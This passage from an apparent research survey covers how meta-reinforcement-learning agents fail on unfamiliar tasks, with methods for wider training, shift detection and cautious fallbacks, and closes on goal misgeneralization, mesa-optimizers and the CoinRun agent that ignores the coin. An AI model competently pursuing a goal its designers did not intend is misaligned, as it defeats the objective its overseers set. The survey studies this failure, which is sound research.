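Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games that followed these probabilities, then applied reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the ideal beliefs. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning had made them more likely to persist after one failure, when persisting was right, and less likely to persist after two, when it was wrong.

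This worked only if the models already used the hammer often enough. The method has the model attempt the same puzzle several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, just as MAML learned nothing from walks without reward. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the hammer even rarer.

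Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch. With about 35 such groups expected, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original budget. More experience can therefore break the loop if the agent occasionally does the right thing by chance. An agent that never does is like the searcher whose training put no goals in one half of the places.

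Whether persistence is right also depends on how long the task will last. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.6 on every pull, while an untested arm has a 10% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0. Testing the second arm once loses 0.6 if it is bad and gains 0.4 on each of $n$ pulls if it is good. The expected gain is $0.04n-0.54$, which is positive only when there are at least 14 pulls. An agent meta-trained on tasks of ten pulls would be right never to test the second arm. If it kept that habit on a task of 300 pulls, it would earn about 11.5 less reward on average than if it tested the arm once at the start.

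## Does training on wider or harder task distributions solve the problem?

If an agent never searches half of the places because no goals appeared there in training, its designer can add some there. In most published tests, wider or harder training improves results on unfamiliar tasks. But it can make an agent slower on common tasks, and it works best when the designer already knows how future tasks will differ.

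### Training on the hardest tasks

Ordinary meta-training maximises the average reward across tasks, which can hide failure on a few of them. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in PEARL, which was trained to make a simulated ant run at target velocities whose two components were each drawn uniformly from −3 to 3. PEARL fell further short of the best possible reward on fast targets than on slow ones, although both were in its training range.

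Their own method, AdMRL, minimises the largest shortfall instead of the average one. It learns a model of how the ant's body moves and uses it to plan for each new target. If $\phi$ stands for the model and $\psi$ for the task, training aims for

$$\min_\phi\,\max_\psi\,\big[R^*(\psi)-R_\phi(\psi)\big],$$

where $R^*(\psi)$ is the best achievable reward and $R_\phi(\psi)$ is what the ant actually earns by following the plan that looks best according to the model. The shortfall is a better guide than the reward itself, because some tasks pay little however well the agent does. Training alternates between the model and the task:

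1. Choose a target velocity and plan for it with the current model.
2. Practise that target in the simulator, using the new data to improve the model and the plan.
3. Compare the first plan with the improved one, and work out which change of target would widen the gap between them.
4. Move the target that way without leaving the square, and start again.

AdMRL earned more reward than MAML and PEARL on average, after training on 10 or 20 tasks instead of 150. It used at most 0.8 million time steps, compared with 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML. However, AdMRL receives the reward function of every new task, whereas MAML and PEARL must infer the task from experience.

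For the out-of-distribution test, Lin and colleagues kept the training square and moved the test targets out to 5. AdMRL's worst shortfall was much smaller than that of two otherwise similar versions that drew their training tasks at random. The comparison did not include MAML or PEARL. The hardest training tasks were at the edge of the square, so AdMRL collected more data on fast running, and its model made smaller errors on the unfamiliar targets. The test shows that a model of the ant's movements can extend to higher speeds, but not that an agent can identify an unfamiliar task, which AdMRL never has to do.

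Searching for hard tasks also requires a family of tasks. Lin and colleagues assume that the designer can write the reward function with adjustable parameters, and they doubt that anyone could define the worst case without such a family.

### The price of preparing for rare tasks

The earlier 100-place search problem shows how wider training slows an agent down on common tasks. Each row of the table is the search that works best when a given share of goals is in the rare half, and each column is the share the agent actually meets. The entries are the average number of episodes the agent needs to find the goal.

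| Search designed for a rare share of | Actual share 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 | 100 | 550 | 2,550 |
| 1% | 55 | 60 | 104 | 301 |
| 10% | 67 | 68 | 80 | 133 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ajay and colleagues derived a formula for the cost of preparing for the wrong amount of shift. They let an imaginary opponent move a limited fraction of the training tasks, and looked for the search that does best against the worst such move. In this problem the opponent moves goals into the rare half, so the answer is the best search for a larger rare share. If the search is designed for a share $r$ and the actual share is $s$, the extra number of episodes is

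$$\Big(c+\frac1c-2\Big)\sqrt{s(1-s)\cdot 50\cdot 50},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{1/r-1}{1/s-1}}.$$

When $r$ is 1% and $s$ is 10%, $c$ is about 3.3 and the mismatch adds 24 episodes, the difference between 104 and 80 in the table. The opposite mistake, preparing for 10% when the share is 1%, adds only 8. A designer who can't tell which share is right should therefore favour the wider search.

Grigsby and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. Training under many strengths of wind and gravity raised the robot's tracking error from 117.2 to 132.7 in familiar conditions, but lowered it from 194.7 to 151.6 in conditions beyond the trained range.

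Part of that loss in performance was avoidable. The robot couldn't work out the current wind and gravity, so it learned a compromise across conditions. Adding a network that infers the conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5 in familiar conditions and 145.9 in unfamiliar ones. A wide prior reduces performance only a little if a few observations are enough to identify the task. In the search problem, a failed episode rules out only one of 100 places, so the agent can't narrow down the location quickly.

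### Several agents for different amounts of shift

We can't know in advance how much the test tasks will differ from the training tasks, so Ajay and colleagues trained a population of agents, each for a different amount of shift. Their method, DiAMetR, starts with an ordinary RL² agent and uses its experience to learn a model of the tasks. The model compresses each task into a short vector and uses that vector to predict the task's rewards or the effects of actions.

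For each further agent, an opponent shifts the distribution of these vectors towards tasks on which the agent adapts badly. A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution restricts how far the opponent can shift it. The agent trains on the resulting tasks, then the opponent adjusts the distribution again, and these steps repeat. A higher limit produces an agent prepared for a larger shift.

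At test time, choosing an agent is a bandit problem. Each agent is an arm, and pulling it means letting the agent attempt one new task for a full trial. Thompson sampling gradually settles on the agent that gets the most reward.

The population can be small. In the search problem, suppose it contains only two searches, designed for shares of 1% and 10%. At about 3%, the least favorable share between them, the better of the two takes 71 episodes, compared with 68 for a search designed for that share.

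On the simulated robots described earlier, whose goals moved outwards, DiAMetR outperformed RL², VariBAD and HyperX. As the shift grew, its performance declined but its lead increased. It did at least as well as the others on the training distribution. Choosing an agent at test time worked better than always using one prepared for a moderate shift. An agent prepared for a very large shift did poorly when the shift was small.

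DiAMetR used 250 trials from the new distribution to make its choice, and the other methods had the same number for fine-tuning. That suits a robot that will do thousands of jobs in a new warehouse, but it is little help to an agent that meets an unfamiliar task only once. DiAMetR's model of the tasks also had useful knowledge built in, since it represented each navigation task as a reward for getting close to a single point. A generic model gave worse results on the shifted tasks.

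### Inventing tasks between and beyond the real ones

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues) also trains on imagined tasks, but creates them by mixing existing tasks instead of searching for hard ones. An encoder turns experience from each task into a vector. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between two vectors matches how much the tasks' rewards and next states differ when the agent does the same thing in both.

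Each new task vector is a weighted sum of existing ones, with weights that add up to one. Suppose two tasks have targets at positions 1 and 2, and the vectors vary linearly with target position. Weights between 0 and 1 produce invented tasks with targets between 1 and 2, while weights between −0.5 and 1.5 extend that range to between 0.5 and 2.5. A decoder then generates the rewards and next states for each invented task, and the agent trains on these together with real data.

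Two safeguards keep the invented data realistic. The encoder must recover the intended vector from the invented data, and a second network learns to distinguish real data from invented data, which pushes the decoder to make them indistinguishable. Errors in the invented next states still made the agent overestimate its future reward, so the researchers blended the invented states with real ones. In two tests with varying body mass, the best blend was only 10% invented.

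In the hardest arm tests, agents trained on the middle blocks of the divided box of target positions described earlier and were tested on the outer ones. The table compares their success rates with those of agents trained and tested on the whole box. LDM is an earlier method that generates imaginary rewards but not imaginary next states, and Amago is a transformer-based agent.

| Agent | Reach, whole box | Reach, outer blocks | Push, whole box | Push, outer blocks |
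|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97% | 48% | 94% | 55% |
| RL² | 95% | 73% | 98% | 38% |
| VariBAD | 73% | 82% | 88% | 65% |
| LDM | 76% | 79% | 83% | 72% |
| Amago | 71% | 43% | 87% | 83% |
| Task-Aware Virtual Training | 98% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

These results are averages of five runs, and many vary by 10 points or more between runs, which may be why VariBAD appears to do better on unfamiliar reaching targets than on familiar ones. The new method's lead on reaching is too large to be explained by this variation. The method also does no worse on familiar targets, so training on invented tasks close to the real ones need not noticeably reduce performance on familiar tasks.

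Most of the method's other tests are easier, because the test tasks lie between training tasks. For example, the half cheetah trained at speeds below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, then had to run at speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agents did nearly as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones when the unfamiliar tasks lay between the training tasks, but the gap was larger when they lay outside the training range.

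Mixing vectors from the training tasks can't add a new kind of variation. If every training task has the same friction, an accurate vector for friction is the same in all of them, and any weighted sum of those vectors whose weights add up to one is that same vector.

### Learning how one task turns into another

A more recent approach trains the learner on the differences between tasks. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, use the example of a cannon that has been fired at speeds from 30 to 60. To predict a shot at 65, their method takes the known path at 60 as an anchor and applies the change that an extra 5 units of speed makes. The training data includes the path at 60 and increases of 5 between other speeds, but not an increase of 5 from 60.

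During training, the network receives pairs of known tasks and learns to predict the second from the first and a description of the change between them. At test time, it gets a few examples of the new task. For tasks that vary continuously, it picks the nearest known task and computes the remaining difference. For tasks built from discrete steps, it tries different combinations of known task and change and keeps the one that best fits the examples.

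On curves with parameters outside the trained range, the method reduced the mean squared error from 0.28 to 0.051 for sine waves with a trend, and from about 120,000 to about 730 for quadratics. The gain was smaller for exponential curves, where the error fell from 1.25 to 0.80. An ordinary network given the true parameters still had errors of 0.25 on the sine waves and 118,000 on the quadratics. Its main difficulty was therefore in making good predictions with parameters that large, rather than in identifying the task.

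Discrete tasks were harder. The last column below gives the results when the researchers supplied the correct anchor or components.

| Test | Ordinary training | Relational method | Correct parts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials of degree nine (error) | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| New compositions of two functions (error) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Parity of six hidden bits, after two to five (accuracy) | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
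| New pairs of text operations (accuracy) | 19.8% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

The last two tests used fine-tuned language models. On the text operations, writing out the reasoning and taking a majority vote over 16 answers reached 30.2%, so the relational method's advantage doesn't come only from extra computation. But the large gaps between the last two columns show that finding the right parts is still a serious problem. For the discrete tasks, someone also has to label how the training tasks are related.

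Ousherovitch and Wang state that their method cannot handle a task that requires an entirely unfamiliar mechanism. It requires the new task to be a familiar change applied to a familiar task, which is much narrower than learning to extrapolate in general.

### What the bounds guarantee

All these results come from particular test tasks. A mathematical guarantee would let a designer calculate in advance how much reward an agent could lose after a given shift. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds of this kind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and tasks are drawn independently, the main one amounts to

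$$\frac{\text{average reward in training}-\text{average reward in testing}}{\text{largest possible reward}}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,(D+I)}.$$

The main quantity, $D$, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution. It measures how much more probable the training tasks are in training than in testing. The other term, $I$, is how much information about each training task ends up in the learned weights and the adapted policies.

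An agent can't lose more than the largest possible reward, so the bound is useless once $D+I$ reaches 0.5 nats. If $I$ is zero and training covers 90% of the test tasks evenly, $D$ is about 0.105 and the bound allows a loss of 46% of that reward. Simple counting gives a tighter limit, because only 10% of the test tasks are new and total failure on them would lower the average reward by at most 10% of the maximum. If training covers only a quarter of the circle and testing covers all of it, the bound allows a loss of 167%.

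The other term is a problem even without any shift. If an agent's adapted policy makes it clear which of two equally likely tasks it is facing, $I$ is at least about 0.69 nats and the bound is already above 100%. The purpose of meta-learning is to adapt to the task, so the bound is uninformative for nearly every agent worth deploying. Liu acknowledges that this part of $I$ does not vanish with more training tasks.

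Wider training can loosen the bound. If an agent trains on the whole circle and the test goals all lie in one quarter, $D$ is infinite, even though the agent has practised every test task. Liu derives a separate bound for training on a broad range and testing on a narrow one. That bound can also loosen as training adds tasks unrelated to the target, but a looser bound doesn't mean the agent performs worse.

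The analysis is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. Liu shows how to split a bound on $D$ into contributions from the starting state, the effects of actions and the rewards. This could help a designer see which part of a shift matters most, but the bounds are too loose to certify a robot.

### Can enough variety cover everything?

The most ambitious version of wider training generates worlds automatically. A designer writes a program with adjustable parts, such as the map, objects, physical rules and goal, and the program combines them differently for each training task. A curriculum can favour worlds of suitable difficulty, since an agent learns little from tasks it always solves or never solves. For AdA, a large-scale meta-trained agent, a team of developers adapted a commercial game engine to produce complex tasks and curricula. Grigsby and colleagues describe such projects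 as rare exceptions, though faster simulators, code written by language models and world models that respond to prompts are making new environments much easier to produce.

Supporters of this approach can argue that if the training tasks are varied enough, any task the agent meets will be one the generator could have produced. Training may not have to include every task, since the transformers trained on tasks from a wide enough cap of a sphere also handled tasks from the rest of the sphere.

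The number of worlds in a training distribution is a poor measure of its variety. One of Grigsby and colleagues' grids has 81 cells that can be arranged in any order, which allows about 10¹²⁰ layouts, but extra layouts did not make up for a lack of variety in rewards. Drawing more samples from the same generator can't vary a feature that its designer held fixed.

Grigsby and colleagues expect objectives to be the bottleneck. A program can easily shuffle a map, but it's hard to write a large set of learnable reward functions that covers everything people might later ask for. An imperfect reward may also stop matching the intended goal when an agent optimises it hard.

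Small gaps in coverage add up, even among the features that do vary. Suppose a generator varies 20 features, each over a range that includes 95% of real-world values. If the features are independent, only 36% of real tasks fall within the trained range on all 20. Widening every range reduces this problem but gives the agent more possibilities to rule out. In the search problem, searching 10,000 places evenly takes 100 times as long as searching 100, so a designer who adds places just in case gives up the speed that meta-training was supposed to provide.

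## How can a learner notice a foreign task, and what can it fall back on?

Even a wide training distribution will leave out some tasks. A learner could limit the damage by detecting such a task and changing how it acts. A detector has to compare the data with the learner's predictions. The learner's posterior is a poor guide because it only gives the relative probabilities of tasks in the training distribution's support.

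### Surprise

One sign of a foreign task is a prediction error larger than the learner expects. For example, the agent trained on arms with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 got stuck on an arm with a reward probability of 0.6. Once it is sure that this is the 0.9 arm, its log loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, after a success and −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats, after a failure. If it were right, its loss would average 0.33 nats per pull with a standard deviation of 0.66. On the 0.6 arm, its loss averages 0.98 nats.

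Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on pull $i$. The surprise after $n$ pulls, in standard deviations, is

$$z_n=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i-0.325\,n}{0.659\sqrt n},\qquad \mathbb E[z_n]=\frac{(0.984-0.325)\,n}{0.659\sqrt n}=\sqrt n .$$

The expected surprise reaches three standard deviations after about nine pulls, but individual runs vary. An alarm set at that threshold goes off after nine pulls in 52% of runs on the 0.6 arm and in 0.8% of runs on a true 0.9 arm. After 25 pulls, the figures are 93% and 1%.

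After 100 pulls, the expected surprise is ten standard deviations. The learned strategy does not use this information, and the same pulls leave the agent almost certain that this is the 0.9 arm.

The agent may not have kept that information. Its running count of successes minus failures is 20 both after 60 successes and 40 failures and after 20 straight successes, which are quite normal for a 0.9 arm. A network that stored only this count could not run the test. RL² also has no output that predicts rewards, so a designer would have to add a predictor, such as the one in VariBAD, and keep separate counts of successes and failures.

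Smaller mismatches take longer to notice. The learner that expects coins with biases of 0.3 or 0.6 needs about 216 flips of a fair coin before its expected surprise reaches three standard deviations, and by then it is almost certain of a wrong bias.

Data can also be suspicious because the learner predicts them too well. An arm that always gives a reward produces a loss of only 0.105 nats per pull for our agent, so a test that looks only for high losses would miss it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in image models. Glow, a model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, gave *higher* probability to photographs of house numbers. The paper's test therefore measures how far a batch's average log loss is from the average on the training data, in either direction, with a threshold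 set using held-out familiar images. It flagged 42% of batches of two house-number photographs and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches.

The test failed in other cases. PixelCNN, a different image model trained on pictures of clothing, had almost the same range of losses on letters of the alphabet as on clothing. The test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. Coin flips show how this can happen. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of one half loses 0.693 nats on every flip, so its average loss on a two-headed coin is exactly what it would be on a fair one.

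### Unusual summaries

Many learners compress their observations into a short vector, and a foreign task may produce a vector unlike those from training. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in amortised Bayesian inference, which resembles meta-training. A simulator generates many datasets from known parameters, and a network learns from them to infer the parameters of any new dataset in a single pass.

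If the simulator is wrong, the network's answer can be worse than the usual result of Bayesian inference with a wrong model. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for Bayesian inference with neural networks, the output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update and may instead reflect the training simulations and the network's own biases.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, trained the summary vectors of simulated datasets to follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. They then compared simulated summaries $z$ with the summaries $y$ of new data, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

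$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[\kappa(z,z')]+\mathbb E[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(z,y)].$$

The function $\kappa$ is large when two vectors are close together. The discrepancy is therefore zero if the two groups follow the same distribution, and it grows as they separate. Repeated simulations show how large the discrepancy gets by chance and so set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a learner on data from a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany and tested it on data from three altered models. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the alteration from a single time series 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. With five series, detection was almost perfect. The test raised no alarm on real German data, and the researchers concluded that their model was well specified for that period. This conclusion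 seems too strong, because there was only one German series, and with one series the test missed one of the altered models 37% of the time.

A summary can also discard the evidence of a mismatch. A network needs only two averages to estimate the centre of a two-dimensional bell curve. With two-number summaries, the test could not detect added noise or a change in the spread of the data. With four numbers, it could detect both, but these changes also distorted the network's estimates more.

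A larger discrepancy also doesn't always mean a larger error. In a test on handwritten digits, the network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then inferred the style of each image. When it also received the digit's label, extreme styles of familiar digits produced a discrepancy of 0.17 and an error of 0.90, while the unfamiliar digit 9 produced a discrepancy of 2.47 but an error of 0.69.

A learner can fail to notice a foreign task if its encoder maps the task onto a familiar one. *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams of agents that classify their current task while playing. On foreign tasks, they predicted the closest class from training. This can be useful if the two tasks call for similar behaviour, but a monitor that checked only the predicted class would not detect that the task was foreign.

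### Disagreement

Several networks trained on the same tasks should agree on those tasks but may extrapolate differently beyond them. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 agents to choose between two urns, each with ten coloured marbles. Green marbles were worth 1, white 0 and red −1. They then added yellow marbles, which the agents had never encountered. The standard deviation of the agents' value estimates rose with the number of yellow marbles, so it measured the degree of novelty.

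Disagreement within an ensemble works less well as a signal when each individual observation is familiar. The two-arm agent receives only rewards of 0 or 1, and any sequence of them is possible under its training distribution. An ensemble of perfectly trained agents would therefore all mistake the 0.6 arm for the 0.9 arm. Real networks might disagree after 60 successes in 100 pulls, because such a record practically never occurs in training, but this isn't guaranteed.

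Researchers can also use a single network to estimate how much predictions would differ across other weights that fit its training data about equally well. This measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than noise in the data. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) applies this measure to in-context learners. Epistemic uncertainty rose over the first few examples and then fell sharply, and random label errors in the examples also raised it. A high estimate may therefore reflect a short prompt or bad labels rather than a foreign task.

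### An alarm for tabular models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, an alarm for unfamiliar data in TabPFN and TabICL, two models that learn from a table of labelled rows in their input. CALD briefly retrains a model's last layers to make it contradict its original predictions on a batch of new rows while still correctly predicting the known labels of a set of familiar rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict and the error on the familiar rows stays high. A low error suggests that the new rows are different.

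The researchers tried CALD and 15 other signals on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. The table averages their results over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

| Signal | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 45% |
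| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (from familiar data) | 65% | 61% |

Most signals react to any change in the data, including changes that do no harm. CALD with TabICL has the best balance between catching harmful changes and ignoring harmless ones, but checking the model's confidence does nearly as well. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful from harmless changes without labels, because harm depends on whether the new rows fall where the model makes mistakes. They also used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, though a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

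CALD compares new rows with the rows already in the table. If the whole table is unlike the model's pretraining data, its rows may still resemble each other, and CALD may not flag them. CALD also does not cover cases where the inputs look the same but their relation to the labels has changed.

The model's own uncertainty may not reveal that a task is foreign. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on the artificial datasets its designers chose for training. *TabPFN* (2025) warns that performance may decline systematically on kinds of data that are rare in its training, and that good benchmark results do not show how much of the data found in practice this training covers.

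### After the alarm

One response is to train the weights on the new task, which often restores performance given enough data. But Xiong and colleagues point out that someone has to start this training, which requires knowing that the task is foreign. They suggest that future agents might detect the shift automatically and explore more widely, which would also help when the agent's old way of exploring finds no reward to learn from.

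Adaptation can also make matters worse. On Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, a version of TabPFN that its developers had pretrained on drifting data lowered accuracy on shifted data by an average of 1.4 points, and every harmful shift remained harmful.

On a bandit task, the agent can switch to an algorithm such as UCB, which never permanently stops trying any arm. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that such algorithms need a measure of uncertainty, such as a count of how often each arm has been tried. The agent's hidden state may not contain those counts, so the algorithm should keep its own or start afresh.

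The benefit is easy to estimate for a cruder rule, in which the agent responds to an alarm by pulling each arm 50 times and then keeping the one that did better. If the arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, the agent loses 10 units of reward during the test and picks the wrong arm about 1.3% of the time. Its total regret over 1,000 pulls is about 12, plus whatever it loses before the alarm, compared with 81 for the original agent.

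However, a false alarm adds a lot of regret. On a familiar pair of arms, 50 pulls of the 0.1 arm add 40 units of regret, whereas the trained agent's regret for the whole task is 0.625. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would add 0.4 on average. UCB would add less by switching away from the bad arm sooner.

Asking a person for help involves a similar trade-off. Suppose one task in 1,000 is foreign, and the agent uses the surprise test after 25 pulls. Only about 9% of its alarms would come from foreign tasks. If help saves 70 units of reward on a foreign task, asking after an alarm is worthwhile only if asking reduces reward by less than about 6 units. A person can also answer questions that no amount of data would settle, such as whether someone reversed the labels in a prompt on purpose.

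If foreign tasks keep arriving, it makes sense for the learner to correct its prior. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, agents that re-estimated their prior from one task to the next soon outperformed Thompson sampling with a fixed wrong prior, and eventually did as well as an agent that knew the right one. In *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update*, Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2021) proved for one class of bandits that an estimated prior close enough to the truth gives performance close to the best.

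### Learning to be cautious

An agent can also fall back on a cautious action, such as stopping or choosing an option with a known payoff. Ordinary meta-training does not teach this. Grau-Moya and colleagues distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A Bayes-optimal agent treats both alike, averaging over its prior and choosing the action with the highest expected reward. An ambiguity-averse agent could instead consider a set $\Delta$ of different priors and judge each action by the worst of them:

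$$Q(a)=\min_{p\in\Delta}\ \mathbb E_p[\text{reward}\mid a].$$

Grau-Moya and colleagues did not program this rule into their agent. They trained it to respond to disagreement, in three steps:

1. Train the 20 agents on urns with green, white and red marbles, then freeze them.
2. Train another agent to choose between urns that may also contain blue marbles. For each choice, it receives only the average and the standard deviation of the 20 value estimates.
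3. Test it on urns with yellow marbles, which neither it nor the 20 agents have encountered.

The final agent tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles if blue marbles had been worth −1, and to choose those urns if blue marbles had been worth 1 or 2. It had learned from experience how to treat unfamiliar things in general. A similar agent in a small grid world collected fewer marbles of an unknown colour if its training had made it cautious, but it also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones.

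Hiding the marbles' colours from the final agent mattered because an agent that could see them might learn that blue marbles are bad and ignore the disagreement. It would then have no useful response to yellow ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues left this problem to future work. The method also assumes that the unfamiliar things in training are a good guide to later ones, although bad blue marbles are no evidence that yellow marbles are bad.

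Caution can be the wrong response for an agent that needs to explore. If the two-arm agent avoided whatever it knew least about, it would stay on the 0.6 arm and never try the better one. Avoiding the unknown makes most sense when a mistake could do lasting damage.

### The price of a broad learner

A predictor can have a fallback without a separate alarm. Suppose a specialist gives the data so far probability $s(x)$, and a broad learner, with a prior that covers many more tasks, gives them $b(x)$. Mix the two with a weight of 0.01 on the broad learner:

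$$m(x)=0.99\,s(x)+0.01\,b(x).$$

As with the mixture over training tasks, $m(x)$ is at least as large as either term alone, which gives two limits on its total log loss:

$$-\ln m(x)\le -\ln s(x)+0.01,\qquad -\ln m(x)\le -\ln b(x)+4.6.$$

The mixture therefore loses at most 0.01 nats more than the specialist on familiar tasks, and at most 4.6 nats more than the broad learner on foreign ones. Both limits apply to the total loss over the whole sequence, however long it is.

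For example, on 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the specialist that expects biases of 0.3 or 0.6 loses about 21 nats compared with a predictor that knows the coin is fair. A broad learner with a uniform prior loses about 3 nats, so the mixture loses less than 8.

The mixture's weights can also warn the agent that a task is foreign. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever learner predicts better, and the broad learner holds most of the weight once it has assigned the data more than 99 times the probability that the specialist has. If the specialist is already sure that it has the 0.9 arm, this takes about 20 pulls of the 0.6 arm. If the data come from the specialist's training distribution, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the broad learner *ever* gains most of the weight to at most 1 in 99. This limit holds however often the agent checks the weights, whereas checking the surprise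 score after every pull would raise that score's false-alarm rate.

### Why the guarantee does not cover action

The guarantee compares learners on the same data, but Liu notes that in meta-reinforcement learning the data come from the agent's own interactions with its environment.

If the specialist keeps choosing the arms, the mixture will learn that the current arm yields a reward of 0.6 and predict its rewards well. It will learn nothing about the 0.8 arm, which the specialist never pulls. The mixture's log loss will stay within the limit while the agent gets 0.2 less reward per pull than it would from the better arm.

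Having the broad learner handle 1% of tasks does not reproduce the guarantee. It would barely hurt performance on familiar tasks, but the specialist would still handle 99% of the foreign ones. Two predictors can both process the same flip, but an agent can pull only one arm at a time, so the broad learner has to influence which arm the agent tries.

A wrong model can even degrade data that were good enough at first. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example in which the agent observes a number between 0 and 1 before choosing one of two arms. One arm pays 1 on average if the number is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while the other pays 0.5 on average regardless of the number. The agent wrongly assumes that rewards change linearly with the number, and it periodically refits its model to recent data.

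When the fit is good, the learner uses the first arm almost only when the number is above 0.5. The next batch of data then contains hardly any cases where that arm gives no reward, so the next fit is bad. The learner then makes mistakes, which produce more balanced data, so the fit improves and the cycle repeats. Average regret fell at first and then began to rise.

Their remedy, Safe-FALCON, tracks the agent's total reward. If the total falls below a limit based on earlier results, the agent returns permanently to a policy that had worked well. In their simulation, this switch happened after more than 4,000 rounds and stopped the rise in regret, but the agent also stopped improving. The method would not help the two-arm agent, because its rewards hold steady at about 0.6 per pull. Detecting the problem there would require comparing those rewards with the expected 0.9.

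## What separates a loss of capability from pursuit of the wrong goal?

A learner that does badly on a task outside its training distribution may no longer act competently, or it may be competently pursuing a goal its designer did not intend. Detecting that the task is unfamiliar doesn't show which of these has happened. Researchers have proposed several tests for telling them apart, but the tests can disagree about the same agent.

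### Two kinds of robustness

Engineers usually think of robustness as a single measure of how well a system keeps working when conditions change. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes splitting it into how well the system's capabilities carry over to new conditions and how well its objective does. Under this split, robust capabilities are good only if the objective is robust too. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, but concedes that neither dimension has an obvious measure.

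This picture grew out of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs its own search, and its mesa-objective is the objective that this search uses. Training selects networks by their results, so the mesa-objective can differ from the training objective as long as it leads to good results in training.

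Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective as the objective a system appears to optimize, whatever happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do this.

In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or wander uselessly, and only the wandering is a loss of capability.

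### CoinRun

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

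*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), discussing the same example, points out that the reward was correct throughout. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" always called for the same behavior. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere. Their original agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins by accident.

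### Agent or device?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. One explanation is that an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed policy $d$ that is not aimed at anything. Each explanation averages over a prior $\eta$:

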